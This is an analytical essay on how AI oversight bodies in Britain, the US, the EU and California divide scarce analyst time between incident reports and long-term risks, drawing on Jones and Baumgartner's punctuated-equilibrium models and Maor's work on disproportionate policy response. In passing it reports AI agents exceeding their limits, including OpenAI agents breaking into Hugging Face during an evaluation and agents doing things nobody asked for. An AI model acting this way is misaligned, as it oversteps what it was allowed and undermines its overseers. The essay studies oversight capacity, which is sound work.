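# How AI oversight bodies divide scarce analytical attention between incidents and long-term risks

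## Who oversees AI, and how much information reaches them

An AI oversight body is a public institution that tests, monitors or regulates AI systems. Most were founded after ChatGPT's release, and they are small. Britain's institute has a little over a hundred technical staff; the European Commission's AI safety unit has about forty people. Companies, journalists, researchers and members of the public find more misbehaviour by AI systems in a month than staffs of that size can examine, so someone has to decide what to read closely, postpone or drop. The same people have to deal with material about events that have already happened and about dangers that have produced few events or none.

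The vocabulary is unsettled. A bill before the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define ten of the terms in use, from "hazards" to "adverse events", according to the essay *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. In plain terms, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or to a breach of its own limits. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused a large one by producing sexualised images. The MP Anneliese Dodds put the number at more than 3 million in a House of Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices before giving the drug. The categories overlap, since an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself)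 may breach its limits by breaking out of its test environment but hurt nobody.

A long-horizon risk is a possible severe harm that has so far produced few or no incidents and may take years to appear. The standard example is loss of control over advanced AI systems. Narayan (2026), a British minister, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, that this possibility "is taken seriously by many experts". Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means deciding which cases to examine first, later or not at all when there is no time for all of them. For example, an office with three analysts that receives twelve reports in one day might take up the two in which an AI system still has access to somebody's network, postpone six and file the other four unread. The office is rationing analytical attention, which is the time of people qualified to interpret such reports.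 The natural unit for it is the analyst-day, or one qualified person working for one day.

### The bodies in late 2026

When Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, it began with four inspectors for thousands of mills, as the minister Narayan (2026) recalled in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The modern body Narayan had in mind was the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. The institute is a directorate of a government department and is not a regulator. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. Narayan's answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its role as building an evidence base for government decisions.

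By July, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its annual report (DSIT, 2026), the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, a report for an Australian news agency, puts the institute's budget at $120 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, which would make the British figure roughly US$80 million. The two figures roughly agree if the first is in Australian dollars. In October the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Canada's institute has $50 million over five years and Australia's has $29.9 million over four, by Dudley-Nicholson's figures.

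Despite this funding, the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Its access can also depend on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed only after 17 days. UK ministers have a power to make regulations on AI safety, intended mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but Rough notes that they had not used it by mid-October.

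The British arrangements are weakest on incidents. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the institute receives systematic information about incidents in critical national infrastructure. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described close collaboration with AI developers, the information-sharing that follows from it and the institute's own research, but named no reporting channel. After OpenAI agents broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face in July, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to such an event and whether they were adequate (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The government has since announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", which would give Britain a team for incidents but would not by itself require anyone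 to report them.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its mandate, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily. A March presentation, NIST (2026), lists its areas of focus at the time as the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. The list does not include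 receiving incident reports, although NIST has announced that the centre recently published practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation.

The ABC News story puts the centre's budget at $10 million. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year, more than five times as much, to carry out what the government's AI Action Plan assigns to it. CyberScoop reported that the centre's parent agency has shed more than 700 positions since President Trump returned to office. NIST's June budget slides (NIST, 2026) include $17.0 million more for AI in fiscal 2027, but the House and the Senate have yet to reconcile their versions. A House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by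 House Science* (2026).

The centre has had unstable leadership as well as funding problems. The government hired a director in April and fired that person within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, and Congress began asking why in August. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. Losing three experienced people may matter as much as a budget cut to an organisation of this size, because a newcomer cannot immediately tell which of fifty test results is unusual. ABC News also reported a more hopeful view, that staff closer to the president might gain prominence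 and perhaps funding.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position of these bodies. The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. But the Commission has few people to do this work. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post that summarises reporting by The New York Times, the Commission's AI safety unit, which is only part of its AI workforce, has about 40 staff, and the 60-member scientific panel on frontier models took shape only in June 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal evaluation, fell into what Parekh calls a gray zone.

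In the United States, the states are responsible for receiving AI incident reports. In California, this falls to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also prepares for wildfires and earthquakes. Its page on the state's frontier AI law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, offers a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The same office therefore receives both incident reports and assessments of risks that may never materialize. New York has placed its own office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and Illinois also has an office that receives reports.

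### What arrives, and what each count leaves out

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notification, typically from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A formal notification sets a deadline and creates a file that somebody must eventually close, whereas an analyst can set a shared bulletin aside.

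Mandatory reports are the smallest stream by design, because the EU and California require them only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. McGregor wrote in June that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such data at scale "does not yet exist". California's law calls for yearly summaries of reported incidents from January 2027, so the state does not have to publish a count for 2026 before then. The count will omit incidents below the legal threshold, where most near misses are likely to fall.

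Voluntary disclosures have grown quickly. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In late September, according to Parekh, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. These two figures can't be used to calculate the share of cases made public, because the larger one covers two companies and presumably includes a great many trivial episodes. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the unpublished episodes were trivial, because the companies sort them.

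McGregor gives a reason to expect that sorting to lead to underreporting. A company that writes down in detail how its product hurt someone creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can obtain in court. American courts have started to treat digital services as products that can be defective, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction. Many firms therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues" (user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model), which serve some of the purposes of an incident file without being labeled as records of harm. An oversight body that asks a company for its incidents may receive a truthful but short list that omits the informative material in the bug tracker.

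Whistleblowers can bypass this filter. Employees, like anyone else, can use California's portal, and the Commission has run a channel for confidential tips about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. The number of tips is a poor guide to the work they create. One internal document can occupy an analyst for longer than a hundred press cuttings, because the analyst has to establish whether it is authentic and complete before using it, usually without asking the company.

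The two best-known public counts of AI incidents rely on press reports. Editors at the AI Incident Database read what journalists and others submit and decide what qualifies. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put the database's tally for 2024, before the recent wave of agent cases, at 233 incidents, 56 per cent more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically and groups those about the same event, and its totals are far higher. Because both counts depend on newsworthiness as well as harm, they miss events inside companies that no reporter hears about, and a rise in either may mean more incidents, more AI in use or more journalists on the subject. Incidents also have no natural unit. A catalogue organised by event gives one entry each to two of McGregor's examples, a camera that read the text on a pedestrian's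 shirt as a number plate and a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide. Grok's 3 million images are quite possibly a single entry too.

The unit of counting is no clearer for model evaluations, which safety institutes produce themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in June that a single study by the institute, in which testers deliberately attacked AI agents, had identified tens of thousands. Both figures may well be right, since the studies may differ in what they count as one vulnerability. Neither figure measures how many of the findings a qualified person has since followed up.

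Evaluations also depend on access and on who does the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" goes too far, because the British institute runs its own tests, although on models that companies agree to share. Even a clean result before release is limited evidence. Dodds complained in the Commons that the institute's advance analysis of models had not prevented Grok's images.

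The remaining stream consists of forecasts and warnings, and it has no clear boundary. It includes the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio. The British government cited that report when it told MPs, according to UK Parliament, that it was alert to the security risks of today and "aware of the risks of tomorrow". The stream also includes California's summaries of internal risk assessments and what Narayan's October speech called "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" at the leading edge of the technology. Nobody can count these sensibly, and an analyst cannot close one by finding out what happened, as an investigator can with an incident file. The British institute has mostly responded by funding research, with a consortium distributing up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems within their operators' intentions. That is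 a reasonable use of money, but the institute's staff still have to read the results.

### Why attention is the scarce good

Herbert Simon, the American political scientist and economist, described the general problem in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Collecting more information helps an organisation make better decisions while information is scarce, but once it is plentiful, the limit is the recipients' time, and more information only increases the competition for it. The organisation must then decide who reads what, and what goes unread. Most of the time a document takes up is that of its readers, who are seldom the people who decided that it should exist. Simon concluded that a new information system, whether a department or a computer, relieves the rest of the organisation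 only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

At half an hour each, reading 20,000 agent episodes, the least that "tens of thousands" can mean, would take 10,000 hours, or 1,250 eight-hour analyst-days. Half an hour is enough to read a log and form a first opinion, but far too little to investigate. A hundred analysts who each work twenty days a month have 2,000 analyst-days, so the British institute's whole technical staff would spend more than three-fifths of a month on the reading and test no models in that time. Forty people in Brussels would need a little over a month and a half. Companies and outside researchers currently do this reading, so these figures describe what would happen if the files went to a public body instead.

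Software can do some of the first reading. By Simon's test, the time saved depends on how much it leaves for people to read. Reducing 20,000 episodes to 200 saves far more time than summarizing each one, which saves rather little, provided that someone qualified checks a sample of the 19,800 the software set aside.

More reporting is therefore not enough by itself. The common pitfalls listed in the workshop slides include assuming that reporting mandates "substitute for response capability" and setting deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. The slides describe the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers with an evident interest in lighter mandates, but Simon's argument leads to the same conclusion on this point. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to take on new work, but in the same article they warn against overstretching its technical staff,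 whom they call its most critical asset.

McGregor advises governments to start by collecting only AI security incidents, because institutions already know how to handle security data and companies resist it less, and to add other harms once there is capacity. This would probably produce a working system sooner. It would also exclude some cases before an analyst saw them. For example, an office that accepted only security incidents would not have opened a file on Grok's images.

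## Why institutions neglect signals and then overcorrect

An office that accepts only security incidents has decided in advance which signals it can respond to. Most institutions acquire some rule of this kind, usually without writing it down, and political scientists have studied the consequences mainly in government budgets. Budgets tend to barely change for years and then jump. Researchers call the jumps punctuations and the pattern punctuated equilibrium. Jones and Baumgartner's *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) traces this pattern to disproportionate information processing, which means neglecting some signals and overweighting others relative to their importance. The explanation applies even to competent, honest officials, because it assumes only that they have more information than they can attend to, which was also Simon's starting point.

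### Small steps and the bell curve

The model starts from an older theory, incrementalism, which dominated thinking about policy change from the late 1950s. Incrementalists such as Charles Lindblom and Aaron Wildavsky held that officials take last year's decision as their base and adjust it a little. Officials have decent reasons to work this way. Small mistakes are easy to reverse, people in a complicated system want to know roughly what to expect, and the overlapping powers of American institutions push everyone towards compromise. In symbols:

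P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t)

Here P(t) is this year's policy (for example, one programme's budget), P(t−1) is last year's, and e(t) is the change between them, which the theory treats as random.

Nobody can predict a single e(t), but a large collection of them should have a predictable shape. Each adjustment is the sum of many small influences, such as a lobby wanting more money, a minister wanting less, rising prices, or the loss of a patron in the legislature. If the influences are numerous and independent, and none of them dominates, the central limit theorem implies that their sum comes close to a normal distribution, or bell curve, even when the separate influences look nothing like one. Under incrementalism, then, a long record of yearly changes should form a bell curve, with most changes near the middle and hardly any very large ones. If economic growth also raises every programme by a constant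 rate k, the percentage changes still form a bell curve, centred on k. The typical American federal programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947.

Researchers compare real records with this prediction using a statistic called kurtosis. They measure each change's distance from the average in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), raise that distance to the fourth power and average the results. A change half a standard deviation from the average contributes about 0.06, and a change five standard deviations away contributes 625, so a few changes very far from the average can make kurtosis large. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, however wide it is. Statisticians call distributions with higher values leptokurtic, or fat-tailed. In budget research, the fat tails usually come with a tall, narrow peak because budgets change very little in most years.

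### Many indicators, or one

Incrementalism has nothing to say about where the adjustments come from, and Jones and Baumgartner regard this as its main mistake. Officials adjust policy in response to information about the world, most of it imperfect. When there are many fallible indicators of a problem, the best method is to combine them in a weighted average:

L(t) = w1·I1(t) + w2·I2(t) + … + wn·In(t) + g(t)

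Each I is the current reading of one indicator, each w is its weight, and g(t) is random error. The weights should reflect how relevant and reliable each indicator is. A decision-maker who changes policy in proportion to L is processing information proportionately. Most people weigh indicators informally, as a legislator does when reading letters, talking to constituents and watching the news before judging the public mood.

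Proportionate processing produces a bell curve because L is a sum of many influences. Jones and Baumgartner checked this with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators and transformed each set with a different function (the third, fifth or seventh power, a logarithm or an exponential) so that none followed a bell curve. Real indicators can be just as irregular. A measure of the threat from North Korea, for instance, might jump after the discovery of a serious attempt to acquire nuclear arms. Yet the equally weighted sum of the five simulated indicators had a kurtosis of 2.94, statistically indistinguishable from the bell curve's 3.

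People under pressure tend to fix on one indicator and let it stand for the whole problem, and seldom weigh all five equally. Jones and Baumgartner call this indicator lock. To simulate it, they gave the cubed indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. This change in weights alone raised kurtosis to 5.65.

The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Elsewhere in the same article, a cubed variable of the same kind has a kurtosis of only 3.70 by itself, and an index made up mostly of that variable should have a similar kurtosis. The result also depends on the dominant indicator having an irregular distribution. If that indicator had followed a bell curve, the index would have come close to one too, and the simulation would have shown no sign of the lock. Jones and Baumgartner concede this, but they call such a case "getting lucky", since there is no reason to expect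 an arbitrarily chosen indicator to follow a bell curve.

Suppose an AI oversight body follows five indicators on a common scale, where 0 is the normal level and each point above it is one standard deviation. Recent reported harm from AI systems is at 0, but test results are alarming, and near misses and whistleblower reports are well above normal. Then one serious hack raises the reading for reported harm to 4.

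| | Before the hack | After the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reported harm | 0 | 4 |
| Evaluation results | 3 | 3 |
| Near misses | 2 | 2 |
| Whistleblower reports | 2 | 2 |
| Capability forecasts | 1 | 1 |
| Index with equal weights (0.2 each) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Index with 0.8 on reported harm, 0.05 on each of the rest | 0.4 | 3.6 |

With equal weights, the hack raises the index by half. An office locked on reported harm sees its index rise ninefold, even though only one of the five readings has changed. Compared with the equal-weight index, the locked office's index was 1.2 points too low before the hack and is 1.2 points too high after it. The same weights produced both errors, so an office can neglect a signal and then overcorrect without changing its habits.

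These errors also accumulate. If the first set of readings lasts for four quarters and the locked office acts on 0.4 each time, it falls 1.2 points further behind every quarter, or 4.8 points in a year. Jones and Baumgartner argue that such gaps grow until officials can no longer ignore them and scramble to bring in what they had left out. They mention the photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, published in 2004. Plenty of information had already pointed to problems, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until they saw the pictures.

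Lock can also form around an indicator unrelated to harm. An office that gave capability forecasts a weight of 0.8 would have an index of 1.15 before the hack and 1.35 after it, so it would hardly respond to a real victim. Lock on reported harm is still the more natural danger for a body responsible for long-term risks, because those risks barely affect that indicator until the year one of them occurs.

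The example's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that equal weights are correct. If most of the whistleblower reports were false and developers could easily game the evaluations, a weight of 0.8 on reported harm might be good judgement. Lock means giving an indicator more weight than it merits, so diagnosing it requires some view of how much weight the indicator merits. Jones and Baumgartner don't discuss how to choose weights, except to note that some fields have standard methods. Makers of educational tests, for example, can estimate reliability by measuring repeatedly. An AI office can repeat an evaluation, but it has no series of past catastrophes against which to check a forecast.

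The model's second assumption also fits AI oversight imperfectly. Jones and Baumgartner describe a world in which information arrives freely, because lobbies, think tanks and agencies all gain by supplying it before their rivals do, and the difficulty is ranking it. This describes the forecasts and press reports that reach an AI office fairly well, but it describes incident data poorly, because companies have legal reasons to withhold it, as McGregor argued. An office may therefore register few near misses either because it ignored the reports or because it received none, and the model alone can't distinguish these cases.

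### Friction

Even an official who weighs signals perfectly has to get an institution to act. Jones and Baumgartner use the word "friction" for the costs an institution must overcome before it acts on a signal. In their model, decision costs come from reaching an agreement and carrying it out. Information costs come from searching for facts. Cognitive costs are harder to notice because they arise when people don't know there is anything to decide.

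Without friction, the response would follow the signal exactly:

R = bS

R is the change in what the institution does, S is the strength of the signal, and b is a constant. A fixed cost C changes this to:

R = bS − C

The institution ignores weak signals. Once a signal is strong enough to justify the attention it requires, the response rises in step with it but stays below it by a fixed amount.

Jones and Baumgartner think fixed costs are unrealistic in politics, because the cost of acting depends on what other people do. A weak signal gives nobody a reason to join in, so the few who care face the whole machinery of delay. Opponents may mobilise against a large change, but a strong signal also brings allies, and these may push for more than the signal warrants. Costs are therefore high, relative to the signal, when it is weak, and they fall as it grows stronger. The article writes this as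 R = bS × C, where C has become a multiplier that holds back the response to weak signals and enlarges the response to strong ones. For the simulations, the authors chose a simple curve with that property:

R = bS³

When b is 1, a signal of 0.5 produces a response of 0.125, a signal of 1 produces 1, and a signal of 2 produces 8. If the two invented offices also respond to the cube of their index, the response of the equal-weight office rises from 4.1 before the hack to 13.8 after it. The locked office's response rises from 0.06 to 46.7, more than 700 times its earlier level, so lock and friction multiply each other's effects.

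In the first set of simulations, Jones and Baumgartner cubed 10,000 random numbers to represent the limits of human attention, then cubed the results to represent the rules of the institution. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, kurtosis rose from 2.998 to 36.3 after the first step and to 977 after the second. For numbers spread evenly over a range, which have thinner tails than a bell curve, it rose from 1.79 to 3.70 and then to 9.73. They acknowledge that the cube is an arbitrary choice and say that only the general shape of the curve matters. When they instead used a square root for the first step, to represent officials who overreact to small signals and then level off, kurtosis fell to 2.50, then rose to 7.53 when they cubed the results.

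Cubing each signal ignores the signals that came before it, but unanswered problems can build up. Jones and Baumgartner therefore built a second simulation with James Stimson, a political scientist who wrote its code, and ran it for a million periods. In each period a signal is drawn from a bell curve. If it exceeds a threshold, the institution responds in full. Otherwise the institution responds to only a fraction of it, and the rest is added to the next signal. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the fraction is zero. Signals of 1, 1.5 and 1 in successive periods then produce no response in the first two periods and a response of 3.5 in the third. An observer who saw only the third period would call a response of 3.5 to a signal of 1 absurd. A signal in the opposite direction reduces what has built up, so in this model some neglected problems go away without a full response.

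The tails consistently grew fatter as the threshold rose and the partial response shrank. When the institution always responded in full, kurtosis stayed at 3 whatever the threshold.

The history of American Social Security, the federal pension scheme, looks much like a run of this simulation. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen 2003) recounts that Congress made only two very minor adjustments to the scheme between 1939 and 1950. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended coverage to many more people. Real spending on the scheme grew by 3 per cent in the fiscal year before the change, 25 per cent in the next year and 37 per cent in the year after that.

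### The budget record

To test the theory beyond anecdotes, Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly percentage changes, adjusted for inflation, in the spending that Congress authorised across federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003. The combined distribution has a very tall peak of tiny changes, with fewer moderate changes and far more large ones than a bell curve would have. Other researchers have found similar shapes in the national budgets of Britain and Germany, in Danish local government and in the spending of Texas school districts. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) call the evidence impressive and note that studies in many countries have reproduced it.

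The friction simulation only partly matches real budgets. Jones and Baumgartner report that the actual distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the simulated one. They attribute the difference to what the simulation leaves out, particularly positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, illustrate this with American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime itself was rising, but the three kinds of attention also reinforced each other, and the researchers could not say which was the primary cause.

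Comparing institutions provides a stronger test than examining the shape of one budget. If friction causes punctuations, institutions that make action harder should have fatter tails. Jones and colleagues ranked American institutions by how hard it is to get a decision out of them and calculated kurtosis for each, using 305,486 observations in total. Every value exceeded 3. Budgets, at the high-friction end, averaged 72. Lawmaking and the steps that lead to it, such as hearings, averaged 23. The group with the least friction, which included elections and the stock market, averaged 6.4. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that friction increases at later stages of the policy process in Belgium, Denmark and the United States.

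Within the groups, the American ranking fits the theory less well. Holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law, yet hearings in both chambers had a higher kurtosis (28 to 29) than statutes (24). Executive orders, which Jones and colleagues had ranked close to statutes, had a kurtosis below 10. The units also differ. A topic that goes from two new laws in one year to six in the next has grown by 200 per cent, and small counts like these produce extreme percentages even without friction. The large gaps between the groups are reasonable evidence for the theory, but the order within each group is not.

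An institution's friction can also change over time. In *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking*, Lewallen (2024) argues that changes to Congress in the 1990s brought more partisanship into specialised policymaking and made it easier for majority leaders to enact their agenda, which disrupted the routines behind small, steady adjustments. A body's record from one decade may therefore be a weak guide to its behaviour in the next.

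### What fat tails prove

Jones and Baumgartner infer disproportionate processing when the changes in an institution's output have fat tails, and small, proportionate steps when the changes form a bell curve. The second inference is easier to refute. An office that ignored every report and set its budget by drawing random numbers from a bell curve would also produce changes that form a bell curve. So would an office that responded only to a single indicator whose changes did the same. And the square-root simulation, in which officials overreact to small signals and underreact to large ones, gave a kurtosis below the bell curve's value of 3.

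The inference from fat tails to disproportionate processing is better, but it depends on how the incoming events are distributed. Jones and colleagues list three conditions under which the central limit theorem can fail even with many influences: the influences depend on each other, one source dominates, or extreme values are so extreme that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is infinite. Some kinds of loss meet the last condition, so one event can outweigh all the others together, and averaging never smooths it away. Suppose that nineteen of a year's twenty AI incidents cost £1 million each and the other costs £1 billion. An office that divided its effort exactly in proportion to the damage would devote 98 per cent of it to a single case, which would look like panic from outside.

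Dependence between indicators is at least as likely to matter for AI. Many companies may build products on the same model, so one flaw in it can raise reported harm, near misses and whistleblower reports in the same week. Five indicators that move together provide little more information than one, and their common cause will determine the distribution of their sum.

A change in the variance of the inputs over time is enough to weaken the inference. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) shows that, under the usual assumptions, the inputs follow a bell curve only if their variance stays constant, and reports that answers to a major public opinion question did not meet this condition. Suppose that signals follow a bell curve every year, but that half the years are calm, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3. If an institution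 responds to every signal in exact proportion, its responses will have a kurtosis of 4.9, not far below the 5.65 that Jones and Baumgartner obtained from indicator lock. Most of these studies create the same problem by pooling calm budget categories, such as pensions, with volatile ones, such as disaster relief.

Jones and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the inputs may not follow a bell curve and that the theory would then lose a convenient standard. They reply that the comparison between institutions should still hold, because institutions that find it harder to act should produce more punctuated outputs whatever the inputs. This is a good answer for institutions that face the same events, as two chambers of one legislature roughly do, but a weaker one for comparing budgets with elections, whose inputs have little in common.

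A different objection is that an institution's uneven responses are not a mistake if responding has a fixed cost. Jones and Baumgartner say that a fixed cost would have no great impact, because the response remains proportionate once the signal exceeds the cost, but the lack of response to smaller signals is enough to produce fat tails. If signals follow a bell curve and every signal, upward or downward, has to overcome a cost of one standard deviation, the responses have a kurtosis of about 12.

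Waiting can also be the best policy. Suppose an AI office needs 72 analyst-days to revise its test suite, however small the revision. An outdated suite wastes one analyst-day in the second month after a revision, two in the third, and so on. Revising every month would take 72 analyst-days a month. Revising once a year takes an average of 6 a month for the revision and 5.5 for the wasted time, a total of 11.5, and no other interval takes less time. Even though its managers are following the best schedule, the office will go eleven months without change and then make one large revision, year after year, and its monthly changes will have a kurtosis of about 10.

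By the model's definition, that office still responds disproportionately, because its actions don't track its signals month by month. The disagreement is partly about whether "disproportionate" describes a pattern or criticises it. Fat tails are evidence that the pattern exists, but not that it is a mistake. Showing that requires an estimate of the harm caused by the delay. In the test-suite example, waiting is better because an outdated suite wastes only a few days. If one outdated test could let a dangerous model through, the office should revise the suite far more often.

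Some researchers doubt that fat tails in budgets need a psychological or institutional explanation. In *Interdependence, Complexity, and Policy Punctuations*, Prange and Serritzlew accept that decision costs and information processing affect how fat the tails are, but say nobody knows why the tails appear everywhere. They conjecture that the pattern follows from four simple observations that must be true of any budget. If they are right, fat tails in a particular agency's spending are not evidence of how it handles information, although unusually fat ones might be.

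Kurtosis is itself an unreliable measure. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach point out that it measures the tails of a distribution and almost nothing about the central peak, although political scientists have often read it as a measure of both. When they removed the most extreme values one at a time from a sample of 10,000, the first three removals changed the result drastically. Jones and Baumgartner's original simulations have the same weakness. The highest possible kurtosis for a sample of 10,000 numbers is about 10,000, and one of their runs reached 9,999.96, so a single number determined practically the entire result. Many studies now use L-kurtosis, a variant that is less sensitive to outliers but imprecise in small samples. Kaplaner and Steinebach simulated a researcher who takes any value slightly above that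 of a bell curve as proof of punctuation. With samples of about 50 drawn from a true bell curve, the researcher wrongly found punctuation nearly 15 per cent of the time. They prefer the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality, which here measures how concentrated the total change is in a few years.

These statistics pool yearly changes and so ignore their order. Segal and Baumgartner raise this objection to nearly all tests of the theory, and they use the same budget data to study trends over several years. Order matters for judging neglect because a budget that grows by 10 per cent a year reaches about 2.6 times its original size in ten years without any one yearly change that would stand out in a distribution. A legislature that did this for an AI institute would have responded strongly to a growing problem, but the usual test would classify all ten years as stable.

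The AI bodies are too new for the statistical test. Britain's institute has existed for three years, so its budget history contains two or three yearly changes, too few even for the Gini coefficient. Researchers who want to know whether such a body responds in proportion to the signals it receives have to examine those signals and what it did about each. The budget studies could rarely do this because, as Jones and colleagues admit, the flow of information into a government can seldom be observed precisely.

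## How to tell whether a response is out of proportion

The budget studies look for disproportion in long records. Moshe Maor's *Disproportionate policy response* (2017) points out that researchers have paid much less attention to actual over- and under-reactions and their effects on the public. To judge a single decision, such as a halt to one product, an observer needs a definition of disproportion that applies to individual cases.

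Maor, an Israeli political scientist, has defined both overreaction and underreaction. *Policy overreaction* (2012) introduced the first idea to cover policies that do "too much" or come "too soon", which research on policy failure had left out. Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines an overreaction as a policy that imposes social costs without producing benefits that offset them. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity*, a study of Italian vaccination policy, quotes Maor's definition of underreaction as a "systematically slow and/or insufficient response" to a greater risk or opportunity. According to Maor's *The implications of the emerging disproportionate policy perspective* (2017), officials who overreact put a policy's effectiveness ahead of its cost, while officials who underreact put cost first.

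Comparing a policy's total costs with its total benefits lets some poor decisions through. Suppose a flaw appears in an AI system that a thousand clinics use to read scans. The regulator's staff estimate the consequences of four responses, in millions of pounds:

| Response | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn the clinics | 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
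| Switch off the faulty function for a week | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Withdraw the whole system for a month | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Withdrawal has a positive net benefit, so it passes Maor's test. It is still excessive, because it costs £3 million more than switching off the function and prevents only £0.5 million more harm. The warning is too weak, because another £0.9 million would have prevented £2 million more harm. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete assessments*, call a policy an underreaction if its net benefit is lower than that of the status quo. Read literally, this definition would not cover the warning, which is much better than doing nothing. They also describe an underreaction as a policy weaker or narrower than the risk warrants, which is closer to what is needed.

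A response should be compared with the best one available. It is an over-response if its cost or scale was clearly above what the problem warranted, given what officials could understand about the problem at the time, and an under-response if it was clearly below.

### Late, unlucky or deliberate

The timing of a response should be judged separately from its size. If the regulator knows enough to switch off the function in week 2 but does so in week 12, the order is the right size, but the ten-week delay was an under-response. If the regulator could not have learned of the flaw before week 11, the delay was not its fault. A large order after a long silence may just be postponed work, as in the simulation of accumulated signals.

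The remedy for inaction depends on its cause. The Italian study uses a classification by the political scientists Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart, in which governments fail to act because of ideology, deadlocked institutions, a lack of tools and resources, or stress that keeps officials from seeing what is important. More analysts would help with the last two causes, but would do little for an office whose minister opposes intervention.

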